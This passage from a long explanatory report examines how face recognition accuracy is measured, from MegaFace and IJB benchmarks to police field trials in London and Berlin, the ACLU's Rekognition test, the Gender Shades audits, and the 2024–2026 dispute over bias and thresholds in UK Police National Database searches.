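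They consider a test with ten distractors about as hard as Labeled Faces in the Wild, and the top systems all ranked the right person first on it more than 95% of the time. The table gives the rank-1 rates with a million distractors, both for the celebrities and for a second set of probes showing 82 people at widely varying ages.

| System | Training photographs | Celebrities | People at different ages |
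|---|---|---|---|
| NTechLAB, large model | 18 million | 73% | 53% |
| FaceNet | over 500 million | 70% | 75% |
| FaceAll | 839,000 | 65% | 25% |
| BareBonesFR | 365,000 | 59% | 12% |
| 3DiVi | 240,000 | 34% | 16% |

Since the probes were the same, the fall in accuracy from above 95% must come from the added strangers. Systems that had seemed nearly equal were now 40 points apart. The ranking also depended on the probes. NTechLAB, a Russian company, narrowly beat Google on celebrities but trailed it by 22 points on photographs of people at different ages. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues suggest that the training pictures may explain this, because a system trained mostly on celebrities gets few examples of ageing. Children were harder to recognise than adults.

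MegaFace can also be used to check a common argument about verification scores. Learned-Miller and colleagues imagine a verification system with 99% accuracy searching a gallery of 901 people, such as the staff of a large office building. About nine of the 900 wrong people (1%) would score above the threshold, along with the right person. They write that picking the right person out of these ten half the time would be "quite impressive", but the identification rate would be only 50%.

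A search is harder, but by less than the office example suggests. FaceNet's errors on Labeled Faces in the Wild imply a false match rate of roughly 0.4%, if they were evenly split between false matches and missed matches. At that threshold, about 4,000 of a million distractors would count as matches. FaceNet still ranked the right face first 70% of the time, though by the reasoning of the office example it should almost never have found it. Most correct matches must score far above the threshold, so most of the 4,000 lookalikes score well below them.

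MegaFace's searches are closed-set, so they don't measure false alarms. The benchmark's separate verification test counts false matches, using 4 billion pairs of photos of different people. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues argue that with a gallery of this size, only false match rates of one in 100,000 or one in a million are meaningful.

### From web photographs to surveillance video

Newer benchmarks from IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, address some of these weaknesses. For IJB-A, the first in the series, people marked the faces by hand, so the collection includes faces that an automatic detector might have missed. IJB-C, a later version, has about 138,000 images and 11,000 videos of 3,531 people. The software being tested compares sets of pictures instead of single ones. Researchers usually report results at a false match rate of 0.01%.

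The best result on IJB-C in the 2025 preprint by Kim and colleagues is 97.99%. On IJB-S, which uses surveillance video, the best system ranked the right person first in 73.04% of searches. The cameras filmed 202 people from various heights and distances at a US Department of Defense site, and the gallery holds good photographs of the same people.

These two figures come from different models, but KP-RPE was tested on both benchmarks. It uses the positions of facial landmarks to cope with badly aligned faces. It scored 97.21% for verification on IJB-C and 73.04% for closed-set identification on IJB-S, so the tasks differ as well as the datasets.

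The change of task can explain little of the gap. On IJB-C, the model missed 2.8% of same-person comparisons at a false match rate of 0.01%. A gallery of 202 contains 201 wrong people, so at that rate one of them would score above the threshold in at most 2% of searches. If both error rates had carried over to surveillance video, the model would have ranked the right person first at least 95% of the time. Most of the missing 22 points must therefore come from the pictures.

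Even the 73% result comes from a very small gallery. Kim and colleagues added photographs of up to 10,000 other people to it and repeated the searches. They don't name the model they used, but its result before the photographs were added was below the best one.

| People in the gallery | Rank-1 rate | Listed people found at a false alarm rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 202 | 62.0% | 46.1% |
| 1,202 | 56.1% | 43.7% |
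| 5,202 | 51.1% | 40.8% |
| 10,202 | 48.4% | 38.0% |

The rank-1 rate fell by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the gallery, close to the 6 or 7 points that NIST measured on visa photographs in 2002. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites another experiment, with galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people, in which accuracy also fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of gallery size. Software has become far more accurate since 2002, but as the gallery grows, it still loses accuracy on hard pictures in much the same way.

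The threshold reduced accuracy more than the extra people did. With only 202 people in the gallery, requiring a false alarm rate of 1% reduced the share of people found from 62.0% to 46.1%. Adding 10,000 people to the gallery, with no threshold, reduced it to 48.4%.

Some results on IJB-S also leave out faces that the software failed to detect. *DaliID* (2023) reports running a detector on crops of all 15 million faces that human or automatic annotation had marked in the footage, and using only the 7.28 million it found as probes. A person whose face the detector never found would not lower the score. Each person appears in thousands of frames, though, so missing half the faces doesn't mean missing half the people. The benchmark's original protocol accounts for missed faces by adjusting recognition results for the detection rate, according to *Video Face Recognition* (2019), so two papers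 can report IJB-S scores that aren't comparable.

### The case for public benchmarks

Huang and colleagues wanted their benchmark to encourage research on ordinary photographs, with rules that made results comparable and a collection that was easy to use. They never presented it as a test of readiness for police or border work. They praised the government tests as "reality checks" and saw their own work as complementing them. They also said in the original report that news photographs have their own biases.

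The benchmark succeeded by that standard. Learned-Miller and colleagues credit some of its popularity to the simplification that critics object to. Verifying pairs was much easier than searching a gallery, so the benchmark attracted researchers who might otherwise have stayed away. A small university group could download the pictures, try a new method and compare it with everyone else's within days. Developers can't do this with NIST's tests, because they never see the pictures their software gets wrong.

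The advances also carried over to harder tests. Kim and colleagues report that academic models trained on large public collections of web photographs perform competitively in NIST's tests, although the best systems still come from companies. NIST uses mugshots and visa photographs that it keeps secret, so models that merely exploited the quirks of public benchmarks should have done badly.

Web photographs were easy to collect partly because nobody asked the people in them for consent. Kim and colleagues note that the creators of two influential training collections, MS-Celeb-1M and VGGFace2, withdrew them because the people pictured hadn't consented. MegaFace used only photographs with Creative Commons licences, but a photographer can grant such a licence without consulting the person in the picture.

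Labeled Faces in the Wild can no longer separate good systems. Kim and colleagues compare a large network, which scores 99.83% on the benchmark, with a network for phones that is about 60 times smaller and scores 99.55%, a difference of about 17 pairs out of 6,000. They use the comparison to show how little accuracy the small network loses, but it can't show whether the two would still be close in a search of a million people.

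Between 2013 and 2015, several companies also sent their scores to the benchmark's curators, including Betaface (98.08%) and the Chinese company Uni-Ubi (99.00%). Learned-Miller and colleagues list these scores separately because the companies gave few details of how their systems worked.

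## Field trials and police use

Tests on stored pictures leave out most of what happens on a street. People walk behind one another, look down at their phones and wear sunglasses, and an officer has a few seconds to decide whether to stop someone the system has flagged. A field trial includes all of this, but testers can't measure how often the system misses wanted people unless they plant volunteers in the crowd to stand in for them.

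### Forty-two alerts in London

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) tried live face recognition ten times between August 2016 and February 2019. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed the last six trials, in Stratford, Soho and Romford, and followed each alert to its outcome (*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, 2019).

The software raised 46 alerts. Fussey and Murray set aside three from before officers were in place and one that repeated an earlier alert for the same person. Of the remaining 42, officers dismissed 16 because they didn't believe the faces matched. They tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four in the crowd. Identity checks on the 22 they stopped showed that eight were the person on the watch list and 14 were not.

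These few events produce several error rates.

| Calculation | Error rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 34 of 42 alerts | 81% | alerts that didn't lead to a confirmed identification |
| 14 of 22 stops | 64% | stops in which officers had the wrong person |
| 16 of 42 alerts | 38% | alerts that officers rejected |
| 34 of about 34,000 faces | 0.1% | passers-by who triggered a false alert |

The crowd of 34,000 in the last row is the calculated number of passers-by at which the critics' 81% and the police's 0.1% would describe the same alerts, not an actual count. Fortune's *Privacy, bias and safety* (2020) printed the two figures together and reported the Met's claim that its system produced false positives only 0.1% of the time. The Met's rate probably comes from the Soho and Romford trials alone, but these produced 40 of the 46 alerts, so the comparison is approximately right.

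The first or second row is the one to use when judging whether to believe an alert, and the last gives the chance that the system will flag someone walking through Soho by mistake. The 0.1% is less reassuring for a police commander, because a street with 30,000 passers-by a day would produce about 30 false alerts. The 38% uses the definition from a review of a similar trial in South Wales, in which an alert was false if the operator judged it to be wrong. By that definition, the false-alert rate would be zero if a careless operator accepted every alert.

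The 81% also needs correcting because it counts as errors 20 alerts that nobody checked. Fussey and Murray warn that eight is the number of matches verified as correct, and that the software may have been correct more often. Even so, *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police* (Davies, 2019) reported that 81% of the people flagged were innocent, and *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) said that the technology got only eight of 42 matches right. The evidence establishes only that between 33% and 81% of the alerts were wrong. The true share is probably near the top of that range. If the four people lost in the crowd were like those whom officers stopped, one or two of them were correct matches, which would bring the share down to about 77%. Any correct matches among the 16 that officers dismissed would lower it further.

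The campaign group Big Brother Watch calculated in 2018 that 98% of police matches nationally were false, and a figure of 96% circulated for the Met's earlier trials. Those trials can't be pooled with the later ones. The first three used a different and apparently less accurate algorithm, according to Fussey and Murray, and Notting Hill Carnival in 2017 produced 96 of the 104 alerts in the first four.

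The Met counted ten people correctly identified and eight arrested across all its trials, according to a written parliamentary answer reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament. The Essex review also has a figure of eight, but it counts confirmed matches rather than arrests and covers a shorter period.

### Do officers catch the mistakes?

Police forces answer concerns about false alerts by pointing out that an officer checks each alert before anyone acts on it. In the London trials, officers caught 16 of at least 30 false alerts, or about half, if all 16 of their dismissals were right. They believed the rest and acted on them. Fussey and Murray called human judgement of the matches "extremely unreliable" and saw a presumption in favour of intervening.

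A correct match could still lead to a bad stop. The Met assembled its watch lists by hand from several databases, which took so long that the records were often out of date. The software correctly recognised some people after the courts had already dealt with the serious offence that put them on the list. Officers then arrested them for a lesser offence that probably wouldn't have put them there. Officers also stopped some people because they had avoided the cameras. The 22 stops don't include these, since the software never raised an alert.

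Neither the 81% nor the 0.1% measures how many wanted people the system missed. For that, the Met enrolled police officers and technical staff on a second list, the "blue list", and used it to monitor the system's performance. The report of a later test by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, gives the results for earlier versions of the software. The system detected about 72% of listed people, missing more than a quarter, and made one false alert per thousand passers-by. These figures are averages over four deployments with 2,000 to 4,000 people on the list.

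### Three systems at Berlin Südkreuz

German police had tested face recognition on volunteers at a railway station in Mainz a decade earlier. Schneier (2007), in *Face Recognition Test Results*, reported that three systems tried to recognise 200 frequent travellers and succeeded 60% of the time at best and 30% on average, depending on the light and other factors. In the press release *Verfälschte Studie zur Tauglichkeit grundrechtswidriger Techniken* (2017), FIfF, a German association of computer professionals, attributed the trial's failure to people not facing the camera.

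From August 2017 to July 2018, Germany's Federal Police ran a longer trial at Südkreuz station in Berlin. At the start, the test list contained photographs of 312 volunteers. The volunteers carried transponders that recorded when they passed the cameras, so the police could tell when a system had missed someone. The main results appear in *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2018), the government's written reply to questions from members of parliament.

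The police tested products from three companies. In the first six months, the individual systems found 68.5% of volunteers on average, according to the members' summary of the police's final report. The figure that attracted attention, 76.7%, was higher because it came from all three systems combined. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, accused the police of deliberately making the results look better than they were.

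The three systems can be combined in two ways. In "OR" mode, the police get an alert if any of the systems reports a match. This finds more of the listed people but also accumulates the false alerts of all three. In "AND" mode, all three have to report a match. The table shows the results and the number of false alerts they imply for the average of 26,000 people a day captured by the test cameras.

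| Months and mode | Volunteers found | False alarm rate | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six months, combined | 76.7% | 0.67% | 174 |
| Last six months, OR | over 80% | 0.34% | 88 |
| Last six months, AND | about two-thirds | 0.00018% | one every three weeks |

A combined system is a legitimate product if the police intend to buy all three systems and run them together. A force that buys one shouldn't expect the combined result, and no force can have the detection rate of the OR mode with the false alarm rate of the AND mode. The AND mode's false alarm rate of 0.00018% is also imprecise, because it corresponds to only about four false alerts among the about 2 million passers-by the police checked in those months.

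The three systems mostly missed the same people at the same moments, perhaps because those people were looking down or someone was in the way. If the misses had been independent, the combination should have found about 97% of the volunteers in the first six months, but it found 76.7%. False alerts hardly overlapped, so requiring the systems to agree cut false alerts almost 2,000-fold. The vote that Pangelinan and colleagues proposed also relies on this lack of overlap.

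The detection rate rose from 76.7% to over 80% in the second half of the trial, although the photographs were meant to be worse. DW's *Facial recognition surveillance test extended* quotes Thomas de Maizière, then interior minister, explaining that the police often have only poor photographs of the people they are looking for, and that the second phase would test such pictures. But the police took the new photographs from the station's own cameras and enrolled several for each volunteer. The software was then matching pictures from the same cameras, which may have made the task easier even though the photographs were poorer. The members of parliament objected that a picture from another camera would have been a more informative test. The higher rate therefore isn't evidence that the software improved or that it copes well with poor photographs.

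The members also calculated that, at a false alarm rate of 0.67%, the system would wrongly flag about 600 people a day at a station with 90,000 users. This assumes that the cameras capture everyone. The government replied that 106,000 people pass through the station on an average day, but the test cameras captured only about a quarter of them. More cameras or a longer list would bring the number of false alerts closer to the members' estimate. The police report mentioned a possible list of 600 people the police consider dangerous. That is almost twice the number of volunteers, so it would roughly double the false alerts.

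The results also call for caution because the volunteers knew about the test and may have looked at the cameras more than other passengers did. The government said that when volunteers asked, the police had told them to behave naturally, and that it saw no reason to expect different results in real use. It also said that an officer would spot any mistaken match by comparing the pictures, but admitted that the trial hadn't tested this. DW's *German controversy over video surveillance* (2019) quotes Horst Seehofer, de Maizière's successor, as saying the system had "proved itself so well that its broad implementation is now possible".

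### The 2023 National Physical Laboratory test

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the most informative British test. In the summer of 2022, the National Physical Laboratory sent 405 volunteers through the crowd at five live police deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff. Most were film extras, and some were police cadets under 18. The volunteers wore badges with barcodes, which staff scanned after each walk past the cameras. They weren't on the list the police were using that day. The laboratory saved the video and later ran it through the same software, NEC's NeoFace, with a list of about 178,000 custody photographs. To measure detection, it added the volunteers to that list.

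The list was so long because false alerts are rare. Each column of results is based on about 4,000 walks, which might have produced no false alerts with a normal police list of up to 10,000 photographs. Mansfield counted the false alerts with the long list and divided by 17.8 to estimate the rate for a list of 10,000. The table shows the results with the first face detection settings the laboratory used.

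| Threshold | Volunteers detected | False alarm rate, list of 178,000 | Estimate for a list of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | below 0.004% |
| 0.64 | 79% | none seen | below 0.004% |

The published headline figure is a detection rate of 89% at the default threshold of 0.60, compared with 85% in the table. The laboratory reached 89% by letting the software accept faces that were less clear or turned further from the camera. This slightly raised the false alarm rate, to 0.30% with the long list and an estimated 0.017%, or one in 6,000, with a list of 10,000. Because the laboratory adjusted these settings on the footage it was scoring, the detection rate on a new street may be a little lower than 89%.

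Dividing by 17.8 is reasonable unless a few people set off an alert nearly every time they walk past. Seven volunteers set off all 12 false alerts behind the headline, but each volunteer walked past about ten times, so even these seven set off alerts on only about one walk in six. Basing the estimate for the whole public on seven people creates more uncertainty than the division does.

At a false alert rate of one in 6,000, the crowds on the four London days (24,000 to 38,000 people) would have produced four to six false alerts a day. Mansfield expects one or two with the threshold at 0.62. According to the table, this stricter setting misses three more of every 100 listed people who pass.

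These results show progress since the Met's earlier trials. The detection rate rose from about 72% to 89% while the false alarm rate fell from one in 1,000 to one in 6,000, despite a longer list. Both error rates improved, so a change of threshold can't explain the gain. The streets, cameras and volunteers differed, so the exact size of the gain is unclear.

Mansfield also tested the software on still pictures of the same volunteers, including selfies and outdoor snapshots. In about 4,000 searches of a gallery of 178,400 photographs, the right person came first every time. A police force could therefore truthfully report 100% for searches with photographs and 89% for live video, using the same software and the same people. The threshold explains almost none of the difference. Only 13 of the still pictures scored below 0.653, so a threshold of 0.60 would have rejected at most 13 correct matches.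 Most of the 11-point difference must come from the video, in which faces were smaller, turned away or hidden.

Crowding lowered the system's detection rate from 91% of volunteers when the street was quieter to 85% when it was busy. On the busiest day, the system detected 91% of volunteers taller than 170 centimetres but only 77% of shorter ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view. The rate for wanted people may be lower still, because the volunteers were told to walk through the camera's field of view and not to look down at their phones.

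### Differences between groups

The software detected 83% of Black women at the default threshold, compared with 90% of the other volunteers. Mansfield judged this difference not statistically significant because a gap that large would arise by chance 5.1% of the time, just above the laboratory's 5% cut-off. A result so close to the cut-off doesn't show that the software works equally well for both groups.

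The laboratory defined a system as "equitable" if the differences between groups were absent, not statistically significant, or too small to matter in practice. The second condition is easier to meet in a smaller test, because chance can explain larger differences when there are fewer volunteers.

The observed differences in false alerts between groups depended on the threshold. At 0.56, 33 volunteers triggered at least one false alert, and 22 of them were Black, although Black volunteers made 29% of the walks. At 0.64, there were no false alerts, so the groups did not differ. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or higher for this reason.

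The evidence at a threshold of 0.60 is thin. Of the seven people with false alerts, four were Asian, three were Black and none was White. Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance, yet seven people drawn at random from these volunteers would include nobody White only about 2% of the time. That calculation deserves less weight because it was chosen after the results were known, but it is a good reason to test more people at the threshold the police are told to use.

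The false alarm rate also depends on who is on the watch list, as Grother's example of two groups in one gallery showed. Mansfield used the still pictures to estimate the rate for a list of 10,000 people whose make-up matched the Met's arrests. At a threshold of 0.56, it was about one in 1,000 for Black men, Black women and Asian men, one in 5,800 for White men, and below one in 10,000 for Asian and White women. At 0.60, it was between one in 4,300 and one in 4,700 for the first three groups and below one in 10,000 for the rest.

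Police and campaigners read the results differently. Before the test, the Met said its own studies had found no difference in how the algorithm behaved across ethnic groups. That now seems true only at a high enough threshold, if at all. Big Brother Watch (2023) replied that the laboratory had confirmed the software's race and sex biases and merely found that the police could use settings to reduce them. It objects partly because it does not trust a police force that critics accuse of racism to control those settings. If the police published their threshold, outsiders could at least check which of the laboratory's results apply.

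The results also apply to only one product. In March 2026 the National Physical Laboratory completed a separate evaluation of a rival product, described in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026).

### Live use from 2020 to 2026

The Met began using live face recognition operationally in 2020, and the dispute over which denominator to use for errors continued. Big Brother Watch cites a deployment at Oxford Circus that February, when the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one genuine one. Seven of the eight alerts were wrong (87.5%), while the false alarm rate across all faces scanned was 0.08%, or about one in 1,200. The group complains that the Met quotes only the second kind of figure, which doesn't depend on how many alerts were right. That is a fair description of the measure, but the share of wrong alerts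 depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd, so anyone judging a deployment needs both figures. The false alarm rate at Oxford Circus was also five times the one in 6,000 that the Met later took from the laboratory's test.

The courts have been more concerned with the rules than with the error rates. Fussey and Murray describe the complaint of Ed Bridges, who believed that South Wales Police had scanned his face at a peaceful protest and while he was Christmas shopping. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's use of the technology was unlawful, partly because its policies gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the list and where to place the cameras. The court also held that the force hadn't done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex, and a low overall false alarm rate would not have met either objection.

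Two recent British trials show that crowd size is a poor measure of a system's usefulness. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, the Met fixed cameras to lampposts and other street furniture instead of vans. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and the police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. Railway police in London scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial that cost £320,000. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports one false match and no arrests that resulted directly from the technology.

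The railway trial did very well by the police's usual measure, with a false alarm rate of about one in 500,000, but it failed as a way of catching people. The false alarm rate would be just as low if no wanted people had used those stations, or if the threshold had been so high that the system missed them all. Distinguishing these explanations would require planted volunteers. The 173 arrests in Croydon are better evidence of usefulness, but they don't measure accuracy either, because they are compatible with different false alert rates. A crowd of that size would produce about 78 false alerts at one per 6,000 passers-by, and about 19 at one per 25,000.

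The police argue that false alerts are now few, that officers look at every alert, and that the people arrested include serious offenders. One arrest in Croydon led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender. Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, argued in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals". The Met plans to install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

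Critics reply that even if errors are rare, they can fall mainly on a few groups, and that errors are not their only objection. Big Brother Watch points to racial bias and to a man whom police wrongly arrested after a face recognition match. In February 2026, Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, set out her own record of the Met's deployments as an alternative to the force's account. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026), she writes that she is not opposed to technology. A perfectly accurate system would still scan hundreds of thousands of people who are not wanted for anything, and no accuracy test can show whether that is acceptable.

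New rules have come slowly. In December 2025 the government opened a consultation on police use of face recognition and other biometrics (APCC, 2025). The Metropolitan Police began reviewing its own policy documents, with new versions due by March 2026. In June, Big Brother Watch was still urging the Met to stop its deployments until Parliament passed legislation.

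## Audits in which the threshold was disputed

The police and their critics in London divided the same alerts by different totals. In the disputes over Amazon's Rekognition and Britain's Police National Database, the two sides disagreed about the threshold. A dispute over software that guesses whether a face is a man's or a woman's was about the task.

### Twenty-eight members of Congress

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US campaign group, tested Rekognition, Amazon's online image recognition service. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots*, the ACLU built a gallery of 25,000 public arrest photographs and searched it for all 535 members of Congress, using the default settings. The test cost $12.33. Rekognition matched 28 members with somebody else's mugshot. Snow (2018), in *Amazon's Face Recognition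 Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, wrote that they included Republicans and Democrats, men and women, and legislators of all ages.

Biometric Update calls this a false match rate of just over 5%, but it is a false alarm rate, because it counts searches rather than comparisons. The test involved more than 13 million comparisons, so if each of the 28 members matched one mugshot, the false match rate was about one in 480,000. That rate would be good for a phone lock, but here it meant 28 false alarms, even with a fairly small gallery.

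Amazon replied the next day. In a post excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018), the company said that the default threshold of 80% suits many general uses but is wrong for public safety, where it recommends 99%. Amazon had also rerun the test with a stricter threshold. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quotes Matt Wood, an Amazon manager, as saying that the misidentification rate "dropped to zero" even though the collection of faces was 30 times larger. Because the collection was so much larger, the rerun is good evidence that a stricter threshold removes most of the errors the ACLU found.

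Amazon's clean result is weaker evidence that no errors remain. If Amazon searched for the same 535 people and the actual false alarm rate was 0.5%, the test would still have produced no false alarms about 7% of the time. At that rate, a police force that ran 10,000 searches for people outside its gallery would get about 50 false alarms.

The bigger omission in Amazon's reply is the miss rate, or what share of correct matches the 99% setting would lose. Software that never declared a match would also have produced no false matches. The ACLU's test couldn't measure the miss rate either, because presumably no member of Congress was in the gallery, so every match was bound to be wrong.

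The ACLU's case rests on its use of the default threshold, which is what a customer gets without changing anything. Axios' *Facial recognition's racial bias problem* (2018) pointed out that nothing stopped a police force from using the service that way. Amazon's advice was also inconsistent. Route Fifty quotes one statement that recommends a threshold of at least 95% for law enforcement, as well as Wood's figure of 99%.

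In early 2019 the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, then Amazon's best-known police customer, told the news site Gizmodo that it neither set nor used a confidence threshold. NIST calls this policy "investigation". Neither the 5% figure nor the zero describes it, because the result depends on the officer who looks at the candidates. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that customers should use the results to "review and consider options using their judgement", which fits this practice better than the advice about 99% does.

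The dispute was also about race. People of colour made up about 20% of Congress but about 40% of the false matches (roughly 11 of the 28). If the errors had fallen on members at random, a share that high would occur only about 1.5% of the time. But the software may not be the only cause of the imbalance, because a group's false matches also increase with its numbers in the gallery, as in Grother's two-group example. To separate the two causes, the ACLU would have needed to test a gallery with equal numbers from each group. Amazon's rerun didn't settle the question either, because it produced no errors to compare across groups.

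### An audit of a different task

Earlier in 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a study of whether commercial software could tell men's faces from women's. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

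Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), using newer versions of the three products and software from Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. Amazon's software misclassified 8.7% of faces overall. It made no errors on lighter-skinned men but misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women.

Amazon objected that the study used facial analysis as a proxy for face recognition, when they are "two separate tools" (Wood, 2019, *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition*).

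He was right that gender classification and face recognition are different tasks. A gender classifier sorts every face into one of two groups, so random guessing would be right about half the time. It doesn't search a gallery or identify anyone. Recognition software has to tell one woman from another, which requires details that a gender classifier can ignore. A system could classify a woman as a man every time and still match two pictures of her perfectly. The 31.4% can't be converted into a false match rate, and anyone who quoted it as the error rate of police searches was wrong.

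The audits nevertheless showed that Amazon was selling a product that failed on nearly a third of darker-skinned women, which a customer who saw only the overall error rate of 8.7% wouldn't have known. They also showed that companies could do better. Between the two audits, the error rate for darker-skinned women fell from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++ and from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM. The photographs and the task were the same, so the software had improved in some way, but the companies knew about the test by then and may have tuned their software to similar pictures.

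They also gave people a reason to test recognition by group. If developers had trained their gender classifiers on too few dark-skinned women, they might have done the same with their recognition software. That was only a suspicion until somebody measured recognition accuracy for each group, as NIST did at the end of 2019.

Amazon also raised the question of thresholds in its reply, the AWS post *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. It told readers to consider the confidence of each prediction along with the prediction itself. This is a fair point, because a customer can discard low-confidence predictions. But then some faces get no label, and if most of those belong to darker-skinned women, the software still works worse for them. An audit at a higher threshold would have to count the discarded faces too.

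### A stricter setting that lasted a month

British police use face recognition to compare pictures from sources such as doorbell cameras with the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run about 25,000 searches a month.

The National Physical Laboratory tested the software, made by the German company Cognitec, on the still photographs it had collected for its 2022 test of the Met's system. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* (2025) covers 3,513 searches for people in a gallery of about 180,000 photographs and 3,914 searches for people who weren't in it. With no threshold, the right person came first in all but three of the searches for people in the gallery. The table shows the results with a threshold.

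| Threshold | People in the gallery found | False alarm rate, everyone | White people | Asian people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

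Press reports said that the system produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for White women. That is the ratio at a threshold of 0.80, where the rates were 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for White women. At 0.70 the false positive rate for Black women was seven times as high as at 0.80, but the ratio was only about 5 because the rate for White women rose to 14.9%. At 0.90 there was no difference. The ratio of 100 is uncertain because White women accounted for about 800 searches, and 0.1% of those is a single false positive, but the gap between 9.9% and 0.1% is not in doubt.

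Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to the council's documents, the share of searches returning a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

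Ministers also knew by October 2024, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police: Biometrics*, but the Home Office didn't publish the findings until December 2025. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only the week before it responded publicly in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), which called the delay "disappointing".

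The police had a reasonable case, because a match is only a lead, which a trained operator and then an investigator must check before anyone acts on it. Checking a wrong lead may take up a few minutes of an officer's time, while missing a correct one may leave a violent man free. The council's documents also say that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

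But the fall from 56% to 14% counts right and wrong matches together, so it doesn't show that the police lost useful leads. Suppose the stricter setting had ended false alarms and still found 92% of the people who were in the database, as 0.90 did in the laboratory. Then about 15 of every 100 searches were for someone in the database, and about 41 of the 56 matches at the looser setting showed only wrong people. The stricter setting would have lost the police about one correct lead in every 100 searches and removed about 41 results that showed only wrong people.

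That calculation probably favors the stricter setting too much. The laboratory's photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, and the same threshold would lose more correct matches on blurred pictures from security cameras. The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test gallery, so some false alarms would remain at 0.90. The police could have settled the matter by checking how many of a few hundred lost leads were correct, but nothing in the published account suggests that they did.

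Critics also doubt that a wrong lead does so little harm. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* describes how police arrested a man called Choudhury over a burglary 100 miles away, although he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day. His photograph was in the police system only because he had been wrongly arrested in 2021, when he was the victim of an attack. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests by March 2026, mostly of Black people. One man, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail.

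The Home Office's public defence gives the software's hit rate at the police setting but not its false alarm rate. Its summary says that "at the operational setting used by police" the software finds over 99% of people who are in the gallery, and that it is more likely to return some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances". Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to disclose the threshold. If the 99% comes from the laboratory's test, the threshold must be about 0.80 or lower. The false alarm rate for Black women was at least 9.9% at every such threshold in the table.

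### What followed in 2026

The police inspectorate examined these searches at the government's request and reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) relays its findings. Some investigators didn't know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and some acted without making enough other enquiries. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Operators had also submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces.

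This weakens the argument for the looser threshold, which depended on people catching the software's mistakes, but doesn't refute it, since "some investigators" could be a few or many. The council's point about wrongful arrests looks weaker too. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an account by a company that sells face comparison software, says the inspectors found that police don't always log their use of the system, so a force might not know that a search had led to a wrongful arrest.

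CaraComp also reports that the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74% of them returned at least one possible match. If the council counted matches in the same way, the police are almost certainly not using the setting that produced the council's 14% figure.

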